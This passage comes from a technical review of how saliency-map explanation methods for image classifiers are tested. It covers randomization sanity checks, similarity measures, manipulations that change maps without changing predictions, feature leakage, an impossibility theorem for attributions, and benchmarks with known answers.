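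They describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns from them. To measure the effect of the network alone, they average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \bigr)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained for task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues tested only natural tasks, for which the difference between $S(x; M_t)$ and $S(x; M')$ may be small even if the saliency method is sensitive to what the network has learned.

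Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where a random network should highlight the wrong thing:

- They erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On a whole digit, its guided backpropagation map was clearly different from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other.
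- They paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. After training on such pairs, a ResNet-18 was right 77% of the time. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both pictures.

Plain gradients did equally well on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation, and that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

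The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores. It also doesn't answer the main criticism of guided backpropagation, that the method ignores the higher layers, because the networks being compared can differ in every layer. A network that has learned to ignore baboons may already filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation would show that without any information from the layers above. A harder test would pair two pictures from classes the network can predict, and compute a map for each class using the same network.

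Averaging over tasks also has a practical weakness. Someone debugging an ordinary digit classifier gains little from knowing that the map would have been different if the network had been trained to spot halved digits.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the usual similarity measures favour noisy maps. For each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the average values and is 1 when they are equal. The other compares the patterns:

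$$s = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within the patch, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, which is positive when the maps tend to be bright in the same places. $C_2$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If the average values are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. The pattern factor $s$ is then $C_2 / (C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)$. For example, suppose both patches have the same average and a variance of 0.05, and $C_2$ is 0.0009, a common value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. The SSIM is 0.60 if the covariance is 0.03 and 0.009 if it is zero. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to the minimum, which is the best possible score.

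A partly noisy method can also do better on the randomization check because of its noise. For example, a map might combine a shape that never changes with speckle that changes completely with the weights. If the shape and the speckle have equal variance, the correlation between the maps before and after randomization is 0.5. If the speckle has three times the variance of the shape, the correlation is 0.25. The second map looks twice as sensitive to the network only because it has more speckle relative to the shape.

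Binder and colleagues think gradient methods did so well in the sanity checks because their maps are noisy. Balduzzi and colleagues had found that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and gradient times input is noisy for the same reason. A low similarity score between the maps from before and after randomization could therefore mean that a map depends closely on what the network learned, or only that it is noisy.

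Adebayo and colleagues never said that passing the sanity checks was sufficient, so the theorem doesn't contradict them. But it does undermine using the scores to decide which of two methods is better.

### What the lower layers pass on

Randomising a network from the top leaves its lower layers as they were. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g\bigl(\phi(x), \theta_R\bigr)$$

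where $\phi$ is the intact lower part, $g$ is the upper part and $\theta_R$ are its random weights. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever $g$ does. An accurate map has to leave such a pixel dark both before and after randomization.

In one test, VGG-16 was kept intact up to layer 12 and the remaining layers were randomised with five different seeds. The LRP maps kept many of their features each time. The outline of a fish still stood out, and a lake and a lawn stayed dark.

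Strongly activated regions are also likely to stay important. Consider one unit in the first random layer, which takes input from $n_L$ strongly active units and $n_S$ weakly active ones. Every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one, and the random weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. If the strong units' total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak units match or exceed it is at most

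$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}} \right)$$

With $K = 5$ and equal numbers of strong and weak units, this is 6%. With four times as many weak units as strong ones, it is 12%. The result covers only a single unit, but it fits what Binder and colleagues saw in whole networks.

Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry a signal past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated significantly with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was appropriate because the network's output hadn't changed much.

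In that example, the layer that produces the class scores kept its trained weights, but the cascade randomises this layer first. Hedström and colleagues found that after this first step, the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes.

A random mixture of fish features still depends on the fish, so a good map of the randomised network should probably still highlight it. But some of those features now count for the class and others against it, regardless of what the network learned, so an accurate signed map should change a good deal inside the fish's outline. Binder and colleagues themselves say that the problem is worst for absolute values. Their argument explains why the similarity shouldn't fall to zero, but it doesn't justify a map that stays identical, as guided backpropagation maps did when Sixt and colleagues randomised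 only the last layer.

### Occlusion puts the methods in a different order

A conflict between two tests prompted the critique by Binder and colleagues. In the first, they took the 30 regions with the highest average attribution in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy. If a map is accurate, the prediction should weaken quickly. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the other test, which randomises the model's weights, guided backpropagation did worse than all three of those methods.

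Binder and colleagues give more weight to occlusion than to the cascade because occlusion is applied to a trained network that someone might use. A network with random upper layers has no practical use, and they find it unclear which property of a working classifier the cascade measures. They also concede that partly blurred photographs are unnatural and that replacing the pixels with something other than blur would give different results.

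The two results are compatible because a map can do well on an occlusion test without containing any information about the class. Guided backpropagation can therefore be a good guide to which pixels the network uses but a poor guide to why it chose one class over another. A speckled gradient map can have the opposite strengths. The choice of test depends on which of these the map is meant to show.

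### Chest X-rays and film reviews

Whether a method passes also depends on the data. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran the cascade on Inception v3 networks trained to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia in chest X-rays. Unlike the original study, they set a pass mark. For each method, they calculated the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. The method passed if the SSIM between its maps from the fully randomised network and its original maps was below that average.

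| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM | Pass mark | Pneumonia: SSIM | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |

Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, an apparent reversal of the 2018 result, but its margin on pneumothorax was only 0.004, which is negligible given the reported spread of 0.076. It also passed only after every layer had been randomized, and its score was too high to pass at all the earlier steps. This agrees with the corrected finding that the method responds to the lower layers but not to the higher ones.

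The plain gradient failed on pneumothorax even though its maps changed more than those of guided backpropagation (an SSIM of 0.250 against 0.355). A method passes if a random network's map of a patient resembles the original no more than another patient's map does. This rule is reasonable, but it sets a stricter threshold for the plain gradient, whose maps for different patients have less in common. The result therefore depends on how similar the maps of different images are, which varies with both the method and the dataset. Five of the eight methods tested failed on pneumothorax, and only two on pneumonia.

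Integrated gradients does much better on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and then randomised its weights from the top layer down. The word importances changed almost completely, with a median cosine similarity near zero, whether or not they multiplied by the input. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the map adds up the attributions for the whole list. Positive and negative values tend to cancel in this sum, and the list has no visible outline that could survive the randomisation. They averaged over only ten examples, but the difference from photographs is large.

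### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the critique by Binder's group, tried to repair the test. Among other changes, they randomised the layers from the bottom up, so that no intact lower layers could pass on the original features. Accuracy collapsed just as fast in this order, but the maps changed more. The maps from guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule, which had seemed almost unchanged when layers were randomised from the top down, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

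Their "smooth" test deals with the speckle. It averages each method's maps over $N$ noisy copies of the image before comparing them:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\!\left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i \right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the trained network's map for copy $i$, $\hat{e}_i$ is the map after randomization, and $\rho$ is the similarity measure, in this case SSIM. If Binder and colleagues are right about noise, gradient methods should lose some of their advantage.

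Averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image raised the similarity scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad considerably, but hardly changed those of guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the largest gap. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that speckle may be a real property of a method, and that removing it first means testing a map nobody would see in practice.

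Their "efficient" test gives up on similarity altogether. It asks whether a map becomes more complex when the whole network is random:

$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

To calculate the complexity $\xi$, one sorts the attributions by value into $B = 100$ bins, where $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. With four bins, for example, a map with 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others has a complexity of 0.94. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over the bins, the complexity rises to 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A higher score is better, and the test needs just two maps per image.

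This measure does not account for where the pixels are. If randomization moved the bright patch from a dog to the grass beside it and changed nothing else, each bin would hold the same number of pixels as before and the score would be 0, the same as for a map that does not depend on the weights.

The efficient test changed the rankings considerably and put guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first on every dataset. Hedström and colleagues also included a fake method that returns random numbers, which a good test should place last. It ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it, by small margins. Grad-CAM can distinguish a cat from a dog in the same photograph, so its ranking below random numbers probably reflects a weakness in the test more than in Grad-CAM.

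Finally, they checked how consistent the tests themselves are by disturbing the images or the network, slightly or severely, and seeing whether the scores and rankings responded as they should. A perfect test would score 1. Averaged over their 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods, the original test scores 0.61, the smooth test 0.62 and the efficient test 0.65. The improvements are modest, and some individual differences were not statistically significant.

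### How researchers use the test in 2026

Newer papers tend to treat randomization as one check among many. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) ran 168 randomization checks on a small vision transformer for medical images and 21,600 other evaluations of its maps, and explicitly declined to treat any single score as decisive.

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) show how much still depends on the similarity measure. They split a trained network into two parts that contain only non-negative weights, so that the original output is the difference between the two. SplitLRP computes maps by applying LRP to these parts, and SplitCAM does so by combining their channels and gradients. To test the maps, they randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after with three of the measures from 2018. Lower values mean that the map changed more.

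| Method | Edge directions (HOG) | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.724 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.148 to 0.319 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |

Randomizing the weights in the last three layers barely changes how SplitLRP ranks the pixels, as measured by rank correlation, but considerably changes how integrated gradients ranks them. Measured by SSIM, however, SplitLRP's map changes more than the integrated gradients map. SplitLRP's map may have changed only in contrast, which would lower the SSIM but leave the rank correlation at 1, because rank correlation ignores how large the values are.

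Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge that SplitLRP is insensitive and attribute this to the non-negative weights, as one would expect from Sixt and colleagues' proof that long products of non-negative matrices lose information about the later layers. But they overstate SplitCAM's sensitivity when they write that it changed more than every older method they tested, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM. Their table supports this for SSIM, but one version of SplitCAM has a rank correlation of 0.729, far above the 0.102 of integrated gradients, which means it changed less by that measure.

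### A yes-or-no question

Binder and colleagues would keep the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomizing the weights changes the map at all, but they object to using it to rank the methods that pass. Every method Hedström and colleagues tested passes this check, including guided backpropagation, because all the maps changed to some degree once the whole network was random. Yona and Greenfeld's worry then applies, because the check gives little help in choosing among these methods.

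The question is more useful when asked only about the top layer, where the network turns shared features into separate class scores. Guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule do badly here. Nie and colleagues, and later Sixt and colleagues, obtained nearly the same map for two different classes from a trained network whose weights had not been randomized. Objections about useless half-random networks, or about features that survive below the random layers, therefore don't apply. Anyone can repeat the comparison with a trained classifier and a photograph of a cat and a dog.

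## Maps that depend on the weights and still mislead

A saliency map can change with the weights, as the randomization tests require, and still mislead. Plain gradients pass those tests, but they can be altered completely without changing any prediction. In some networks, they also highlight parts of the image that the classifier ignores. Methods that correct the gradient share some of these faults and add others. A theorem also limits what the attributions can reveal for one large family of methods, which includes integrated gradients.

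### Adding the same function to every class score

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to change a gradient map at will. They add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every score:

$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

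The factor $e^g$ cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of the score becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, where $g$ can be any function.

Suppose a network with two pixels and two classes gives "cat" the score $x_1$ and "dog" the score 0, and let $g = 5x_2$:

| | Cat score | Dog score | Gradient of the cat score | Probability of cat on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | $x_1$ | 0 | (1, 0) | 73% |
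| Altered network | $x_1 + 5x_2$ | $5x_2$ | (1, 5) | 73% |

The altered network's map mainly highlights the second pixel, which has no influence on the classification. This network would still pass the parameter randomization test, because replacing the 1 and the 5 with random numbers would change the map.

Differentiating the probability instead of the score avoids the problem:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \Bigl( \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k \Bigr)$$

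Adding $g$ to every score adds $\nabla g$ to the first term in the brackets and, since the probabilities sum to 1, to the second as well, so the two additions cancel. Both networks in the table give (0.20, 0).

The probability also has drawbacks. It can rise merely because another class's score falls, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores. Its gradient also nearly vanishes when the network is confident. With two classes and a probability of 99.99%, it equals the difference between the score gradients divided by about 10,000. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate the gradient of the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. They also show that a tiny, rapid wave, like the one in the SmoothGrad example, can greatly change the gradient of the loss while hardly changing the loss. So although a shift in the scores doesn't affect the probability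 gradient, other changes that leave the predictions almost intact can.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied the same trick to a large classifier, VGG-19, and used Grad-CAM to locate a soccer ball. Maps computed from the pre-softmax scores were badly distorted, but maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. In one case, the altered network's score map kept highlighting the upper left corner, while the other maps highlighted the lines on the grass.

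Ordinary training does little to prevent such a shift, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why the maps of ordinary networks look sensible. They suggest that $e^{S_c(x)}$ roughly estimates how common images like $x$ are among pictures of class $c$. The gradient of the cat score would then show how to make the picture a more typical cat, which isn't the same as showing how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

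To test this idea, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with extra terms that improved or worsened this hidden estimate. They then generated pictures of each class by following the score gradient from a random start, and tested whether a separate classifier could recognise them.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Hidden estimate improved | 72.2% | 72.8% |
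| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Hidden estimate worsened | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The last network had the noisiest gradient maps, although it classified more accurately than the second. Another test deleted the pixels that each of the four networks' maps marked as unimportant and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Maps from the second and third networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own maps did. A map can evidently do well on a deletion test by showing what members of a class look like, even if it comes from another network.

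### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, shift the images instead of the scores. They add a constant $m$ to every image and adjust the biases in the first layer to compensate. A unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ then receives

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

which is what it received before. Everything after that is also the same, including the predictions and the gradient.

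In their experiment, the first network read MNIST digits with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second read the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0. Both were right on 98.3% of the images, but some of their maps differed:

| Method | Effect of the shift on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None |
| Guided backpropagation | None |
| Gradient times input | Changes |
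| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | None |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | Changes |

SmoothGrad inherits the behaviour of whichever method it averages.

The two-pixel contrast detector shows how large the change can be. Subtracting 1 from both pixels doesn't change their difference, so the detector's biases need no adjustment. Image A goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (−0.1, −0.9), and the score stays at 0.8. Gradient times input goes from (0.9, −0.1) to (−0.1, 0.9), so the positive attribution moves from the first pixel to the second. Integrated gradients with a white baseline gives the same result, since 0 now stands for white.

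Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same map after a uniform shift because the baseline shifts with the images. Kindermans and colleagues changed the map by letting the shift $m$ vary from pixel to pixel. They chose a hand-drawn cat as the target map $\hat s$ for one digit and solved $(x + m) \odot \nabla S = \hat s$ for $m$, so that gradient times input would produce the cat. They kept $m$ between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. Gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline all showed a cat as the explanation for the digit.

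This failure is easier to excuse than the one caused by the score shift. Integrated gradients depends on $x - x'$, so adding $m$ to the baseline as well would restore the original map. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to remove the shift would fix many of the methods, though it would not protect them from every possible transformation. They add that a person would notice the cat but might miss a similar distortion in a map of audio or text. The plain gradient passes this test only because the two networks have the same weights apart from their biases, and it still fails under the score shift.

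### Evidence that leaks in from other images

Both of those results involve deliberate changes to a network, but *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) shows that a normally trained network can have misleading maps too. Each image in its BlockMNIST dataset stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern of lines in every image and carries no information about the class.

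A ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network each classified 99.99% of new images correctly. Blacking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the classifiers didn't need it. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both the pattern and the digit.

Shah and colleagues propose "feature leakage" as the explanation, in which the map for one image also highlights places where other images have their evidence. They tested this by training the same kinds of network on images that always had the digit on top. The gradient maps then highlighted the digit and left the pattern dark.

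A version with ten pixels shows how leakage arises. In each image, one of the first five pixels is 1 or −1, its sign gives the class, and all the other pixels are 0. Adding up the first five pixels classifies every image correctly:

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The gradient is 1 for all five pixels, whichever of them holds the signal, and 0 for the rest. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can have the same pattern of gradients. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, at least one classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes has a gradient that is equally large in every block that could hold the signal and zero in the others. Networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-pixel images, had this pattern and made no errors.

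The gradient itself is correct. If the third pixel holds the signal, raising the first would still increase the score, because the network would treat it as more evidence. The map therefore shows where evidence can appear in other images. But a viewer who takes it as an explanation of this image will wrongly conclude that the square pattern contributed to the classification.

Multiplying by the input would solve the ten-pixel case, where the empty pixels are 0, but it wouldn't zero out the bright pixels in BlockMNIST's square pattern. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the pattern too. For some images, relevance propagation on the ResNet highlighted only the pattern.

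Training the networks to resist adversarial attacks largely removed the leakage. Their gradient maps highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. The ten-pixel case suggests why. If an attacker can change every pixel by 0.35, the simple sum is no longer safe, because five such changes can move it by 1.75, which is more than enough to reverse a signal of 1. A safer rule ignores small values:

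$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \bigl[ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5) \bigr]$$

The attacker can now reduce the signal pixel from 1 to 0.65, but the score stays positive, and the attacker can't raise the other pixels to 0.5. On the original image, only the signal pixel turns a ReLU on, so it is the only pixel with a gradient. In the experiment, the signal pixel also had by far the largest gradient in robust networks with one hidden layer.

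Ordinary photographs have no block that is known to be empty, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect test. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, trained a new network on the resulting images and recorded its accuracy. They then did the same with the pixels with the smallest gradients. If large gradients mark the useful pixels, accuracy should be higher with the largest-gradient pixels. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was lower whenever they kept less than about 40% of the pixels. For another network, DenseNet-121, with 20% of the pixels kept, it was about 5 percentage points lower, but about 15 points higher after robust training.

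The test assumes that the new network learns the same features as the old one, which Shah and colleagues call its main limitation. Results also varied, and a fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers did reasonably well. BlockMNIST provides stronger evidence because the right answer is known. The random starting weights don't seem to explain the poor results on photographs, since gradients before and after training were uncorrelated. A randomization test looks for this kind of change but would not reveal that the learned gradients point to the wrong pixels.

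### Redrawing the map with an invisible change

A map can also change drastically between two images that look identical. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, added noise to 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs by randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, whether the maps were made with plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

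That is less serious than it sounds, because chance alone would give an overlap of only about 2% in a photograph of typical size, and the overall shape of the maps changed little. Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps much more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

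Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the new map would look like. They searched for a small change $\delta$ to the image that minimises

$$\lVert h(x + \delta) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the saliency map, $h^t$ is the target map, $f$ is the network's output for all classes, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The search needs second derivatives, so they replaced each ReLU with SoftPlus, as Janizek and colleagues did. They then tested the result on the original network.

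With VGG-16, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog gave it the saliency map of a cat. In another example, the manipulated map contained a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated. The method worked on 100 images for each of six kinds of map, including guided backpropagation and relevance propagation with the $z^+$-rule. No classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Guided backpropagation maps can thus change greatly when the image changes imperceptibly, even though they barely change when the top layers get new weights.

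The explanation is geometric. All the images with a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface keeps the score constant, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners. For example, take a network that outputs the brighter of two pixels:

$$S = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

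The images (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) both have a score of 1. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first image and (0, 1) for the second, so changing each pixel by 0.01 moves all the importance from the first pixel to the second.

Large images make this worse because many tiny changes add up. If a unit's weights are equal in size and form a vector of length 1, changing all 150,528 numbers in an image by 0.01 can move the unit's input by 3.9. For a CIFAR image, with 3,072 numbers, the figure is 0.55. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that maps of CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb.

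Dombrowski and colleagues propose rounding off the corners by computing the map with SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

A large $\beta$ gives nearly a ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle curve. They prove that, as long as the gradient doesn't vanish,

$$\lVert n(x) - n(x') \rVert \le \beta\, C\, d(x, x')$$

where $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between two images measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. Halving $\beta$ therefore halves the upper limit on how far the map can turn. In the example with two pixels and $\beta = 1$, the gradients become about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), which are practically the same.

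Smoothing mostly restored the original maps of manipulated images, and a $\beta$ near 1 worked well. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. For a single ReLU unit, smoothing gives the same result as averaging the gradient over a particular kind of noise. The method is therefore closely related to SmoothGrad, but it is faster because it needs only one backward pass.

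The smoothed map also has SmoothGrad's drawback of describing a slightly different network. On the image (1, 0.99), darkening the second pixel has no effect on the score, but the smoothed map gives that pixel almost half the importance. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the original maps correctly show the network's sensitivity at each image, and that the abrupt changes come from the network itself. Someone needs the unsmoothed map to learn about that exact image, but should probably use the smoothed one for a statement that also holds for nearly identical images.

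### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, covers any method that is complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP. The theorem imagines someone who sees only the attribution of one pixel and has to choose between two descriptions of what happens to the score when that pixel changes by up to $\delta$. For instance, the score might rise with the pixel or fall with it. If specificity is the chance of being right when the first description holds, and sensitivity the chance when the second does, then

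$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than chance. A guarantee has to hold for every network that fits one of the descriptions, including the least favourable one.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the pixel must be free to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question, as a black baseline does if the pixel is bright enough. Second, the class of possible networks must include ones that combine any behaviour inside that range with a wide choice of piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size generally satisfy this.

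A single input is enough to illustrate the result. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, four small networks give:

| Score | Attribution | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Score rises |
| $2x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 1 | No change |
| $3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 1 | Score falls |
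| $1 - x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 0 | Score rises |

The first three functions share an attribution but respond differently. The first and last are identical for every input above 0.5, but their attributions differ because the functions differ near the baseline. Linearity extends the example to networks that sum separate functions of many pixels.

The plain gradient distinguishes the first three networks, with slopes of 1, 0 and −1. The theorem does not apply to it because it isn't complete, and the paper proves that it reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, which most methods describe correctly. Real networks might avoid the problem too, if training makes the cases that mislead these methods rare.

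Bilodeau and colleagues looked for such an escape in practice by training ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, then changing single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output and at finding the pixels to which the output was sensitive. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data with few inputs. Single pixels are a harsh test because each has little effect, and people usually ask about whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but these experiments don't show how often attributions fail for groups.

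The theorem concerns complete and linear methods, and it shows that one attribution can fit opposite behaviours. It doesn't show that two methods must disagree, but later descriptions sometimes overstate the result. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

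The theorem also does not apply to running the network on altered images, though the number of runs needed depends on the question. Someone might want to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% of its range can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the pixel does, the paper's formula gives five random trials a 92% chance of detecting such a pixel. For a watermark of ten pixels that can change in any combination, it takes about 20,000 trials for the chance to exceed 90%. But finding out only what happens when the watermark is painted over takes just one more run per image.

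## Tests with known answers and tests with people

Nobody knows which pixels a classifier used in an ordinary photograph, so many researchers use the pointing game, which scores a saliency map by how well it highlights the object named in the label. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) argue that this assumes the classifier uses that object. If a network recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove, an accurate map will score badly, and an inaccurate one that highlights the bat will score well. Some newer results have the same weakness, including the gain on small objects that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reported.

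Researchers can avoid the problem by training a network on images that leave little doubt about what the network relies on. They can also test people by showing them saliency maps for some images and asking them to predict what the network will do with others.

### One image, two networks

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. With ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images for each combination, they had 100,000 images. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed parts of the images to check what each network needed:

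| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Yang and Kim tested saliency methods on images of scenes with objects pasted into them, using one network trained to classify the object and another trained to classify the scene. A pasted dog is essential for classifying the object but useless for classifying the scene, so a good map of the same image should be much brighter on the dog for the object network. They averaged each map over the object's pixels and subtracted the scene network's average from the object network's. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the methods they tested, while guided backpropagation gave the object similar values for both networks.

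They also trained ten scene networks on images in which a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in up to nine other kinds of scene. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, it was a strong clue, and removing it cut the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. It was no clue when it appeared in every kind of scene. The drop in accuracy stayed between 14 and 21 percentage points when the dog appeared in up to six kinds of scene, then fell abruptly to at most 2 points when it appeared in seven or more. Grad-CAM followed this pattern more closely than the other saliency methods, while the dog's edges stayed visible in guided backpropagation maps for all ten networks.

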